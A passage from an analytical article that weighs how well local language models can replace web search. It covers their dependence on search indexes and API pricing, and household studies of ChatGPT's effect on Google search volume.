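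The study's headline figure of 88.7 percent is higher, but it counts a question as handled if any of the 20-odd models got it right. To match it, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. The 71.3 percent is the score of gpt-oss-120b, which few personal computers have the memory to run, so the scores for smaller models show what an ordinary machine could do.

| Model | Memory at 4 bits | Real chat prompts | Reasoning questions |
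|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59 GB | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 GB | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 GB | 48.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 GB | 50.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | – | 81.9% | 82.9% |

The scores in the chat column probably reflect style and helpfulness more than accuracy, because GPT-5 scored below gpt-oss-120b on chat but was the stronger model on every other test in the study. The researchers had another model compare each chat answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a tie or better as a success, so a fluent answer with a wrong date could easily pass.

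The prompts don't look much like searches either. Nearly half were about art, design, entertainment or media, a category that includes a lot of creative writing, and under 1 percent were about sales. The study gives no separate results for news, local businesses or shopping. It is good evidence that a strong laptop can handle much of what people ask a chatbot, but weaker evidence that it can answer their Google searches.

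Its figures are also a year old, and small models have improved since. Epoch AI's estimate of a lag of a year or less is for models that fit on one top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. In its data, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on a PhD-level science test in December 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter model from LG reached 74 percent the following July. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. The April 2026 result from Artificial Analysis fits the estimate, since Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium setting about eight months after GPT-5 came out. But Li's flat trend suggests that the estimate doesn't hold for recall.

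*OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford group's next study, moved from single questions to longer tasks in writing, research, coding and scheduling. When Qwen3.5 9B replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in existing assistant programs built around Opus, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 points.

A large hosted model then analyzed the failures and revised the setup, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and sometimes the small model's own parameters. Only changes that helped on held-out examples were kept. The revised setups ran entirely on the device. They came within 3.2 points of the best hosted model on average and matched or beat it on four of the eight benchmarks. So a good part of the gap came from using software designed for a bigger model. Few users would do this tuning themselves, but a company could do it once and ship the result to everyone.

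### The kinds of search, one by one

A small model can answer questions about settled facts if they are well known, such as how many grams are in an ounce or what the capital of France is. In Li's test, which has seven grades of question, a 7-billion-parameter model answers the two easiest grades. A 32-billion-parameter model, about the largest that most good laptops can hold, answers the three easiest. On harder questions the model usually still answers just as fluently, even though the answer may be wrong, so an obscure fact such as the opening year of a provincial museum is better looked up.

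Local models are best suited to questions that ask for an explanation. Answering "How do vaccines work" takes knowledge that thousands of pages repeat and some skill in explaining it clearly. Technical questions are an exception. For about 59 percent of the Stanford study's reasoning questions about architecture and engineering, none of the local models found the right answer. Medical questions also need care, because smaller models do worse than larger ones when there are no answer choices.

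Without retrieval, a model of any size can't answer questions about current news or prices. For example, it will keep naming last year's champion until the device's owner installs a newer model.

Questions about local businesses expose both weaknesses. Few web pages mention a village pharmacy, so its details are the sort of fact that small models lose first, and its opening hours may have changed since the model was trained. Even the largest hosted models would struggle to answer such questions from memory.

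People looking for a particular site mostly want to reach it, and a model can only supply an address. It will probably get a large bank's address right. For a small credit union, it may make up a plausible one, which is worse than giving no answer because a fraudster could register that address and collect passwords.

A model on a personal device can answer the general questions shoppers ask first, such as what to look for in waterproof hiking boots or whether a heat pump suits an old house. It can't answer later questions about current prices and stock, such as which shop has the boots today. Google would therefore keep the last search before a purchase, which advertisers want most, but could lose some of the earlier ones, which can also be valuable.

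If a local model searches the web, it can attempt all of these, though the query then leaves the device.

### Who runs local models?

These studies all measure what local models can do, not how many people use them. Good usage figures are scarce, and download counts are a poor substitute because one enthusiast may download 20 models in a month and use two, while a company's servers may download the same file repeatedly.

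Any count also has to separate two groups. The first is people who choose a model and run it with a program such as Ollama or LM Studio. They can ask it anything, so they could replace some of their Google searches. The best results require an expensive graphics card or a computer with a lot of memory, which rules out most households for now. Smaller models are available, including two of Google's Gemma 4 models, which Willison (2026) lists at effective sizes of 2 and 4 billion parameters, but models of these sizes have the weakest recall.

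The second group is far larger and consists of people whose phone or browser came with a model, such as Apple Intelligence or Google's Gemini Nano. Most of them never chose it and may not know it is there. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, on-device models still do only trivial tasks, such as adjusting the tone of a message or completing a sentence. Having a built-in model is therefore weak evidence that someone has stopped searching on Google. That could change quickly if Apple or Google let the model answer general questions, though that company would then decide which questions still went to a search engine.

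## What does a local model still need from a search engine?

A model on a laptop needs a web index to answer questions about anything recent or local. Such an index is far too big to keep on the laptop, and only a few companies maintain one. If Google's were the only one, local models would change little, because queries that need fresh information would still go to Google. So it matters who else maintains an index, what they charge, and how good their results can be without Google's click-and-query data.

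### What stays on the device and what leaves it

Suppose someone asks a local assistant: "My father has just come out of hospital in Leeds and needs his tablets tonight. Where can he get them?" The model can't answer from its parameters, so it writes a search query, perhaps "pharmacy open late Leeds". The program running the model sends the query to a search service, with a key that identifies the paying account. The service searches its index and returns a list of results, each with a title, a web address and an extract. If the extracts aren't enough, the program downloads a page or two from the websites. The model then reads the text and writes its answer.

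The details about the father and the hospital stay on the laptop. The search service receives a query for a late-night pharmacy in Leeds, linked to a particular account, and usually the internet address the request came from. Any website whose page the program downloads also receives that address.

The model writes the search query, so the user may not know what it contains. Microsoft says its hosted assistant, Copilot, builds a Bing query from a few words of the prompt or of an uploaded file, and lets the user see the exact query afterwards. A local assistant that works the same way could send a phrase from a private letter to a search company. A careful program would show the user the query and ask for permission before sending it.

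Some lookups don't need a search company. The text of the English Wikipedia compresses to roughly 25 GB, which fits on most laptops, and a local model can search a stored copy offline. That would cover many of the obscure facts that small models don't retain, such as the year a provincial museum opened. It won't help someone find a pharmacy open tonight or the price of boots, because the copy goes out of date and doesn't include most shops.

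### Who keeps an index, and what one costs

The three general indexes, Google's, Microsoft's and Brave's, differ greatly in size. A Google witness testified in the US government's case against the company that its index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Brave, a small company that also makes a browser, says its index has more than 30 billion pages.

Keeping the pages current is harder than downloading them once. Refreshing 30 billion pages once a month means fetching a billion a day, or about 11,600 every second. For 400 billion pages, it is about 154,000 a second. Crawlers avoid much of this work by visiting a news site every few minutes and a rarely visited page a few times a year. But this requires knowing which pages are worth revisiting, and an engine with many users has better information about that.

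The best-known cost estimates come from the same court case. Google estimated in 2020 that Apple would have to invest around $20 billion to reproduce the infrastructure behind Google Search. Apple's own estimate, from 2018, was $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search. Both figures are for a full replacement that could serve Apple's customers at Google's standard, so supplying assistants with pages would cost less. Brave built an independent search engine for far less. In 2021 it bought the technology of a failed German search engine, Cliqz, and by 2023 it had stopped relying on Bing for its web results. Common Crawl, a charity, publishes a crawl of a few billion pages roughly every month, which anyone can download free. It lacks daily updates, ranking and a defence against spam, which account for much of the cost of a search engine.

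Two European projects are building web indexes. In 2022 the European Union gave €8.5 million to OpenWebSearch.eu, a group of universities and computing centres, to build an open index that others could turn into search engines. The group opened a pilot version in 2025. The grant is less than a thousandth of Google's $20 billion estimate, so the project is better seen as a shared resource for researchers and small firms than as a rival to Google. Ecosia and Qwant, two small European search companies that had mostly shown other companies' results, set up a joint index in 2024 and began answering some French searches from it in 2025.

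Amazon has also started selling web search to developers of AI agents. Its cloud division, AWS, describes the service in *Introducing Web Search on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. AWS says that Amazon refreshes the index continually, with new content appearing within minutes, and promises that queries don't leave its own systems. A company with its own data centres can evidently still enter this market, which weakens the claim that nobody can build an index any more, though Amazon is not a typical newcomer.

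### Who sells access, and on what terms

For years developers could buy Bing's results through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another, and many small search engines depended on it. On 12 May 2025 Microsoft announced that it would close the service and that every existing connection would stop working on 11 August. Its developer documentation confirms that the service closed that day. However, DuckDuckGo and other large customers were to keep their access, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026*, which cites Wired and has the wrong year in its headline.

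Microsoft told everyone else to move to a service called Grounding with Bing Search ("grounding" means retrieval). PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, calculated at the time that the replacement cost 40 to 483 percent more than the old interfaces. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing* now lists it at $14 per 1,000 searches and restricts it to certain Microsoft products, so other programs, including a model running on someone's own laptop, can't use the results directly at any price.

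By the end of 2026 Microsoft had partly reversed this. It now sells Web IQ, a search service that works with any model, and Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises* lists ChatGPT and Copilot among the assistants that use it. Web searches cost $7 per 1,000, and reading given pages costs $1 per 1,000. Web IQ also includes data on 207.5 million places, with addresses and opening hours, which would answer the pharmacy question. Microsoft is also testing, with selected customers, a collection of more than 40 billion shop offers that would show who has the boots in stock.

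Microsoft sets strict terms for the service. It reviews each application before granting access and may refuse. A customer can't store the results, resell them, train or evaluate a model on them, or use them to create a competing service. If a country's law requires payment to news publishers, the customer pays it. Microsoft may also collect the end user's internet address and requests. It offers to keep no record of queries only to certain business customers in regulated industries, so the privacy that draws people to local models isn't generally available.

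Google, by contrast, is restricting access to its full index. Its Custom Search JSON API let programs search the whole web for $5 per 1,000 queries after the first 100 each day, and a related free tool let website owners add a Google search box. The API no longer accepts new customers and will end on 1 January 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* announces that new search boxes can cover at most 50 websites and that old ones will lose the option to search the entire web on the same date. Anyone who needs the full index has to fill in a form, and heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that Google has published no price for it.

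Google sells fresh search results to developers, but only for use with those of its own models that it lists, and developers must also switch on Google's suggested searches. According to Google's developer price list, paying users of its recent Gemini models get 5,000 free searches a month, then pay $14 per 1,000. Brave's *Alternatives to the Google Search API* points out that Google bills for every search the model makes, so one question can lead to several charges. Brave sells a competing service, but Google's price list confirms this.

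The owner of a downloaded model has no ordinary way to buy Google's search results, but Google's cloud platform sells those of another company, Parallel. Google's *Expanding Choice in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* introduced Parallel's web search, and developers may pass the results to other companies' models.

### Copying Google's results without permission

When Google won't sell its results, other companies copy them. SerpApi sends automated queries to Google, extracts the results from the page and sells them as data. Hobbyists do something similar on a small scale with SearXNG, a free program that forwards a query to several search engines and combines the results.

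Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes its search results, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. A federal court dismissed the claims in July 2026 because blocking scrapers from public search results didn't by itself amount to such a lock (Southern, 2026, *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*). Google rewrote its complaint to stress the licensed content on its pages, but the judge dismissed that version in November (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

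The ruling is a limited win for scrapers. The judge found only that Google hadn't alleged enough facts, not that scraping is lawful, and gave it until 30 November to try again. Schwartz adds that Google seems to be keeping many scrapers out by technical means anyway. An assistant that depends on scraped Google results could stop working at any time, so scraping is a poor foundation for a product, though a hobbyist may not mind.

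Qwant, a small search engine, complained to France's competition authority about Microsoft's terms for supplying search results. The authority found too little evidence that Microsoft dominates that market, according to PPC Land, which counts Google and Microsoft as the two main suppliers.

### What would it cost one person?

Someone whose local assistant searches the web ten times a day makes 300 searches a month. Brave's *Getting started* lists a price of $5 per 1,000 requests, so those searches would cost $1.50. Brave gives every account $5 of credit a month, so this person pays nothing.

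But one question often needs several searches. An assistant asked whether a heat pump suits an old house might search for running costs, grants, noise, insulation and local installers. At five searches per question, the same 300 questions take 1,500 searches and cost $7.50, or $2.50 after the credit. The table shows the same calculations for the other services, after any free allowance and excluding the cost of the model.

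| Service | Price per 1,000 | 300 searches a month | 1,500 searches a month | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | $5 | free | $2.50 | any model |
| Microsoft Web IQ | $7 | $2.10 | $10.50 | any model, after approval |
| Grounding with Bing | $14 | $4.20 | $21.00 | certain Microsoft products |
| Grounding with Google Search | $14 | free | free | listed models only |
| Google's JSON API | $5 | free | free | existing customers, until 1 January 2027 |

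These are small sums for anyone who can afford the laptop. Opening an account, entering a card number and pasting a key into a program will put off more people than $2.50 a month. But search is now expensive compared with generating the answer. At the earlier estimate of half a watt-hour per answer, the electricity for 300 answers costs under 3 cents, while 300 searches have a list price of $1.50. Even for someone using a hosted model, one Brave search at half a cent costs about 12 times as much as the $0.0004 that Roodman and Bye found for answering a hard science question.

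Search prices also aren't falling the way model prices are. In October 2025 Brave charged $5 per 1,000 searches for results that developers could give to a model, the same as now. Heavy users pay less than they did, because the faster plan then cost $9. Light users get fewer free searches, since the free plan allowed 2,000 a month and today's credit buys 1,000. The theory of complements predicts something like this, though one small company's price list is weak evidence, and a price held at $5 could reflect what crawling costs. Still, prices from $5 to $14 for roughly the same thing, with so many conditions attached, don't look like those of a commodity market.

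### Why publishers let Googlebot in

A website's owner can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which the large companies mostly obey. Since 2023 many publishers have used the file against companies that collect text to train AI models. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of training text. It found that in a single year, site owners fully closed off about 5 percent of the text, and 28 percent of the text from the most important and best-maintained sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

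Googlebot differs because it collects pages for both ordinary search and AI Overviews. A publisher that blocks it disappears from the results that bring in most of its readers. Google offers a separate setting, Google-Extended, that keeps a site's text out of Gemini's training, but it didn't cover AI Overviews when Google introduced it. A newspaper that disliked the summaries could either accept them or stop Google from showing any extracts from its pages, which would also make its ordinary listing less attractive.

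A new search engine has no readers to offer sites in exchange for access to their pages. The discussion site Reddit, for example, closed its pages in 2024 to crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it, and for a time Google was the only large search engine that could show recent Reddit posts. Google was reportedly paying Reddit about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed its own agreement with Reddit, so access was for sale, but a company the size of Brave would struggle to pay such prices to dozens of sites.

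The blocking figures overstate the problem for search, because most of the blocks are aimed at training. Companies such as OpenAI now use one crawler for training and another for search, so a publisher can block the first and allow the second. An assistant on a home computer may also reach pages that a data centre's crawler can't, because it fetches one page at a time over a household connection and looks to the website much like a person with a browser. The harder problem is finding pages, since the assistant can only fetch those it has found through somebody's index.

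### How much are clicks worth?

Suppose most people who search for "jaguar top speed" skip a car dealer's page at the top and click on the third result. A search engine that records these clicks can move the third result up. Google sees far more of these choices than anyone else, and the US government argued that this advantage keeps rivals from catching up.

In August 2024 the judge in the case, Amit Mehta, largely agreed. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together, and 19 times as many on phones. Of 3.7 million distinct search phrases compared, 93 percent had appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. He concluded that user data improves search at every stage, from deciding which pages to crawl to ranking the results. These counts don't measure how much Google's extra data improves its results.

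Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using Bing's internal records. They took 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year and followed them for the next twelve months, recording how often people clicked on the top result, the industry's usual measure of relevance. Using new terms let the researchers watch Bing's data on them grow from almost nothing.

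Clicks on a search term can fall over time even as the results get better. When a term concerns a news story, the first people to search want to read about it, while later ones may only be checking a date, so comparing early searches with later ones would be misleading. The researchers saw clicks drift down over time, with a jump upwards when Bing changed the top result. To isolate the jumps, they replaced the actual click on each search with a prediction based only on which page was on top, then measured how that prediction rose as searches accumulated.

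The click-through rate on the top result closely follows the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount. For Bing, doubling its current data would add about 0.6 percentage points, and access to Google's data would raise the rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

That gain corresponds to about four times Bing's current data. The judge's ratio of nine to one suggests a larger multiple once phones are included. With ten times the data, the formula gives a gain of about 2.1 points instead of 1.3, which is still small.

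Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, with good reason. They assume that more data affect clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order. They also apply a pattern found in new search terms to old and very popular ones. Their main version ignores what Bing learns about one query from similar ones, though a second version that allows for this gave similar numbers. The team has ties to both companies, since Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five authors have worked at its research arm, and a fourth has consulted for Google.

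Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a similar effect in search records from Yahoo, where going from 1 search to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by 3 to 5 points. The Bing formula gives 6.1 points for the same change, so its estimate of the value of data isn't unusually low. Schaefer and Sapi also found that a search engine learns faster about a query when it knows more about the people searching. A service that receives anonymous queries from local assistants would lack that information.

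Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) seem at first to disagree. They worked with Cliqz, the engine whose technology Brave later bought, and varied how much user data it had while keeping its ranking method fixed. With enough data, Cliqz could produce results about as good as Google's, and the remaining difference came from less popular searches. They treat a lack of user data as an important reason why small engines are worse.

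Both findings can be true. Bing already has billions of searches, so more data improves its average result only slightly, while Cliqz had very few. If the Bing formula holds for much smaller engines, one with a hundredth of Bing's searches would get clicks on about 20 percent of its top results, 3.5 points below Bing. The average also doesn't show how well an engine handles rare searches. More than 38.7 percent of searches on Bing were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year, and a small engine has almost no data to learn from for these. A small local model is also least likely to answer them from memory, so they would make up a larger share of the searches a local assistant sends to a search engine than they do of searches on Bing.

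### Can a model judge pages without clicks?

Before language models, search engines could judge a page's meaning only crudely and used clicks to compensate. A model that can read the page may need fewer clicks. The best evidence is Google's own RankEmbed, a part of its ranking system that matches queries and pages by meaning, even when they share no words. According to Judge Mehta's second opinion, in September 2025, Google trained a later version on a hundredth of the data that its earlier ranking models used, and it gave better results, especially on rare queries. Small engines are weakest on rare queries, so they ought to benefit most from the technique.

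Google still trained RankEmbed partly on clicks and partly on scores from people it pays to rate pages. A company with no clicks could buy ratings or have a language model produce them. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2023 that a language model predicted what searchers wanted as accurately as human raters did, and much more cheaply. But Mehta found in 2024 that generative AI had not yet removed or much reduced the need for user data. His finding rested on evidence from a 2023 trial, and models have improved greatly since.

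Assistants also need less exact ranking than people do. People rarely get as far as the sixth link on a results page, so an engine that puts the right page sixth is of little use to them. An assistant can read ten extracts in a few seconds and use the sixth, so a rival index's remaining gap with Google matters less. Strong hosted models benefit most. Extra text often misled Pandey's small models, so a phone-sized model may answer badly when given one good extract and nine irrelevant ones.

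A model can't tell from a page's text whether to believe it. A fraudster's copy of the website of the small credit union, whose address a local model might invent, can match the real one word for word, and a model that judges by meaning will rate them equally. A search engine can tell them apart because thousands of members have clicked on the real one and other sites have linked to it for years. Clicks and links also help it choose among 40 shops that all describe themselves as the best place for hiking boots. Links and lists of known frauds help even without clicks, but these are the searches where people have money at stake, and the ones advertisers pay for.

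Microsoft evidently still wants this information. The Web IQ terms require customers to report, within 15 minutes, which results their assistant cited and which of those the user then acted on. Microsoft treats failure to report as a serious breach unless it has granted a waiver. An assistant that runs entirely on someone's laptop but searches through Web IQ would therefore still send click data to a search engine, though to Bing rather than Google.

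## Are people searching less on Google because of chatbots?

People already do many searches in ChatGPT instead of Google. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product at OpenAI, said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's search volume. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, found this surprising because Google says its own search volume is at an all-time high.

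Google searches can keep growing even if chatbots replace some of them. If Google went from 100 searches to 105 over a year and ChatGPT went from 10 to 21, both grew because people asked more questions in total, but Google might have reached 110 without ChatGPT. Company totals can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT, so researchers have to follow individual households and compare those that started using a chatbot with similar ones that didn't.

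### How good is the one-fifth figure?

Fry counts a search each time ChatGPT looks on the web to answer a question. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Verge, adds that he left out requests to define a term or explain a simple task. The figure therefore omits most questions like the one about grams and ounces, which ChatGPT can answer without searching. The same account says that OpenAI probably relies on Bing for much of its search, alongside its own index, though some people suspect that it passes some queries to Google.

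The Google figure in this ratio is harder to check. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, Fry didn't give a source for it, and OpenAI hasn't explained how it compared ChatGPT's search volume with Google's.

Browsing records give a much lower ratio, though they are older. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, Zhu and Gu, 2026) uses data from Comscore, which logs the web requests of a large panel of US households on desktop computers. The panel made 61.7 million Google queries between October 2024 and July 2025, or about 6.2 million a month. In July 2025 it sent about 215,000 messages to ChatGPT, or 3.5 for every 100 Google queries in an average month. Many of those messages won't have triggered a web search.

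Going from 3.5% to 20% in 16 months would take a nearly sixfold rise. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in mid-2025, and Fry now puts the number at 1.2 billion, so user growth explains less than a doubling. Phones, other countries and heavier use per person could account for some of the rest. Comscore's count may also be too low, because ChatGPT had only recently begun using the type of web request that reveals each message. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) also notes that traffic data differ from OpenAI's figure. One-fifth is probably best treated as a high estimate.

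### Households that took up ChatGPT

The November 2026 revision of Shi and colleagues' paper tests in two ways whether ChatGPT reduces searching. One test follows 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, meaning at least three weeks in a row. For each week, the researchers compare the change in these households' searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo with the change among households that had not yet taken up ChatGPT but later did. These future adopters are a fairer comparison than people who never try a chatbot, who may differ from adopters in many ways.

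The table gives the change in weekly searches per household. It also splits the adopters at 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search, which looks things up on the web, to people without an account. Paying subscribers had received it on 31 October 2024 and free users with an account on 16 December.

| | All adopters | Adopted before 5 February | Adopted from 5 February |
|---|---|---|---|
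| Searches a week before adoption | 35.3 | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| Change in weeks 0–3 | +8.8 | +13.0 | +6.2 |
| Change in weeks 4–19 | −5.7 | −0.5 | −14.8 |
| Change in weeks 20–30 | −13.8 | −13.7 | no estimate |

Searches rose by a quarter when households took up ChatGPT. By weeks 20 to 30, they were down by 13.8 a week, or 39 percent of the starting level.

The estimated 39 percent fall is uncertain. It comes only from the 366 households that adopted ChatGPT before February, because later adopters had not been using it long enough to contribute an estimate for those weeks. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 13 percent to one of about 65 percent.

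The households also chose when to start using ChatGPT, so a change in their lives could explain both why they started and why they later searched less. For example, someone who loses a job might search Google for vacancies for two weeks, then try ChatGPT to write application letters. If they have a new job by the summer, they may search less than in the week before they tried ChatGPT because they no longer need to look for work. Shi and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups' searches before adoption, which counts somewhat against this explanation. It doesn't rule it out, since a sudden change could prompt extra searches and a first try of ChatGPT in the same week. The early rise in searches could come from new needs that sent people to both services, or from ChatGPT's answers giving people more things to look up.

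The quicker fall among late adopters fits the idea that ChatGPT replaces searches better once it can look things up. But many late adopters drop out of the data after a few weeks, which changes the mix of households. Over weeks 0 to 19, late adopters' weekly searches fell by 12.8 more than early adopters' did. Among the 54 late adopters who could be followed for the whole period, the gap was only 7.5, which is within the margin of error of zero.

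### When OpenAI opened ChatGPT Search to everyone

The February comparison avoids the problem of timing because OpenAI chose the date. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT only without an account, and so gained web search automatically on 5 February, with 429 households that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT.

The method subtracts one group's change from the other's. If the ChatGPT households went from 30 searches a week to 27 and the Gemini households went from 28 to 25, both fell by 3, perhaps because people search less in the summer, so the estimated effect of the new feature would be zero. The method would go wrong only if something else changed for one group and not the other at about the same time. That is less likely than someone trying ChatGPT because their needs have changed, so this comparison is the stronger of the two.

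On average, the feature had no detectable effect on conventional searches over the following 25 weeks. The estimated effect was 0.00 searches a week, with a margin of error of roughly 3.7. The typical household in the group made 18.5 searches a week, so a rise or fall of up to a fifth could have gone unnoticed.

This test is also narrower than the adoption comparison. All 945 households were already using ChatGPT, and the comparison households were already using Gemini, so the subtraction would cancel out any shift of questions to chatbots that happened at the same pace in both groups. The result is evidence about adding web search to a chatbot people already had, but it provides little evidence about whether having a chatbot at all reduces searching.

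The July 2026 version of the paper gives an idea of how much the choice of households affects the results. The researchers pooled 3,882 households from all three openings of ChatGPT Search and compared them with households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. They reported that searches fell by 9.4 percent on average and by 17 percent after 20 weeks, but those figures did not hold up when the paper was revised.

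### Light searchers

The average of zero combines different results for light and heavy searchers. Among households that had made 18.5 searches a week or fewer before February, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or about 36 percent. Among those that had searched more, searches rose by an estimated 2.9 a week, which could easily be chance. When the baseline was all 18 earlier weeks instead of one, the estimated fall for light searchers was 2.8 a week, still clearly different from zero.

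Light-searching households had only 0.109 more ChatGPT sessions a week, or one every nine weeks, but made about 33 fewer searches over those nine weeks. One conversation would not replace that many searches. The most likely explanation is that the data miss most use without an account. The researchers count a session when a browser loads a stored conversation, and only 348 households on their panel ever did so without logging in, whereas 936 sent a message without logging in during July 2025 alone. Web search may also have made existing conversations more useful without adding new ones.

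Shi and colleagues chose the split at 18.5 after trying alternatives, and they call the inference exploratory. Trying several splits makes it more likely that one half shows an effect by chance, so someone should repeat the test on other data before anyone relies on the result.

Even if the finding holds, a fall among light searchers affects Google's total less because they search less. If half of all households search 10 times a week and the other half search 60 times, a 36 percent fall among the light searchers removes about 5 percent of all searches.

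### Which searches move

The researchers looked at where searches led because they couldn't see what people typed. After February, visits from search engines to online tools, such as Microsoft's calculator for maths problems, fell by an estimated 46 percent in the ChatGPT group. Visits to the websites of brands such as Apple fell by 27 percent. Visits to social media did not detectably change, presumably because someone who wants to watch a video on YouTube has to go there.

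The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline, the declines for tools and brands shrink to about 10 percent each, and neither is distinguishable from zero. If the decline for brands is real, it would worry Google more than the decline for tools, because people reading about a new phone are often about to buy one.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, used Comscore records that included the words people typed into search engines, which gave them a better view of the searches themselves. They studied 2,041 households that started using a chatbot between December 2022 and December 2023. Searches for information fell, whether short or long, including those phrased as questions. Navigational searches for a single brand name did not fall, and the number of search advertisements the households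 saw did not drop significantly.

People are much less likely to visit another website from ChatGPT than from Google. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a click to another site, against 31.1 percent of Google queries. The difference was 29 percentage points when they compared the same households in the same weeks, and it hardly changed after they also accounted for what people were browsing at the time. Three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it in ten months.

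ChatGPT also sends a smaller share of its referrals to ad-supported sites than Google does, by 27.5 percentage points, and a larger share to reference works, academic publishers and software tools. A newspaper that depends on advertising therefore has little reason to see ChatGPT as a replacement for Google and good reason to keep letting Googlebot crawl its site.

### Do other studies agree?

Padilla and colleagues also found a delayed fall in searches. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a magazine published by the university where two of the researchers work, they did not change until about the twentieth week, then fell, ending up 21.7 percent lower.

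Padilla and colleagues used much the same method as the adoption comparison, and Shi and colleagues borrowed it from them, so both studies share the weakness that people chose when to start using chatbots. But Padilla and colleagues also found that adopters' visits to email, shopping and news sites didn't change, so adopters weren't simply spending less time at their computers. Finding the same delay in two periods about two years apart also helps. The delay may be the time people take to learn what a chatbot is good for, though neither study tests that.

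In 2023, chatbots had almost no access to the web and couldn't report recent news. ChatGPT now can, so one would expect people to have cut their searches by more than they did then. The estimated fall is larger, at 39 percent compared with 22 percent in 2023, but the margin of error on the later estimate is wide enough to include 22 percent.

Gholami and colleagues conclude that chatbots can complement search, a more favorable finding for Google. In a preliminary draft that uses Comscore data from 2019 to 2024, they report that people searched more for a short time after starting to use a chatbot and continued to visit a wider range of websites. The brief rise matches what Shi and colleagues saw in the first four weeks.

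They also recorded the browsing of 308 Americans who used Chrome on Windows, most of them recruited through Facebook advertisements, and split it into sessions that ended after 30 minutes of inactivity. Among people who used chatbots, about 8 percent of sessions included one. Sessions with a chatbot but no search engine were rare. Sessions with both were the longest, averaging about 21 websites, compared with 17 for sessions with only a search engine. When people switched between the two and didn't go back, 60 percent of the switches were from the search engine to the chatbot.

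These numbers describe people who use both tools for complicated jobs. They don't measure how often those people would have searched without the chatbot. Someone who needs 21 websites to plan a holiday might have needed 30 before. The group is also small and self-selected, so the 8 percent is a poor guide to everyone else. The brief rise in the Comscore data doesn't rule out a later fall, since in the other two studies searches didn't fall until weeks or months after people took up a chatbot.

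### Most people use both

The web-traffic firm Similarweb found that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). These users could still be searching much less. A household that cut its Google searches by 40 percent, from 35 a week to 21, would still count as a Google user, as would one that cut them to one a week.

In Comscore's records, the share of US desktop households that used ChatGPT in a given month rose from 4.6 percent in October 2024 to nearly 8 percent in mid-2025, while the share that used Google stayed near 49 percent. Shi and colleagues also found that 79 percent of ChatGPT sessions occurred within half an hour of a search engine visit, but only 3 percent of Google sessions occurred that close to chatbot use.

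### The forecast of a 25 percent fall

In 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that chatbots would cut the volume of traditional search by 25 percent by 2026, according to *AI Is Not Killing Google* (Collins, 2026). If Google's statement about record volume is right, the forecast was badly wrong, since other search engines are too small to account for such a fall. But Google has a strong incentive to report record volume, and the total depends on what it counts as a search. If each follow-up question in AI Mode counts, the total could rise while people visited Google less often.

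Gartner's forecast was close to the fall in searches among people who took up chatbots, but it was wrong for searchers as a whole because so few people took them up. In the panel that Shi and colleagues used, 1,361 of 45,386 households, or 3 percent, used ChatGPT for three weeks in a row at any point in the ten months. If those households searched about as much as the rest, a 39 percent fall among them would reduce total searches by a little over 1 percent, which ordinary growth could easily offset.

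A 39 percent fall among adopters would reduce all searching by 25 percent only if adopters accounted for 64 percent of searches. Desktop data from 2025 can't show how close adopters are to that share at the end of 2026, because ChatGPT has far more users now and many of them use it on phones, which Comscore's desktop panel doesn't cover.

### Google's share with ChatGPT counted

Google's global share of searches, the usual measure of its position, was about 90 percent both before ChatGPT and more than two years later (Marketplace, 2025). But that measure leaves out chatbots, so it would stay the same if Google lost half its searches to ChatGPT and other search engines also lost half of theirs.

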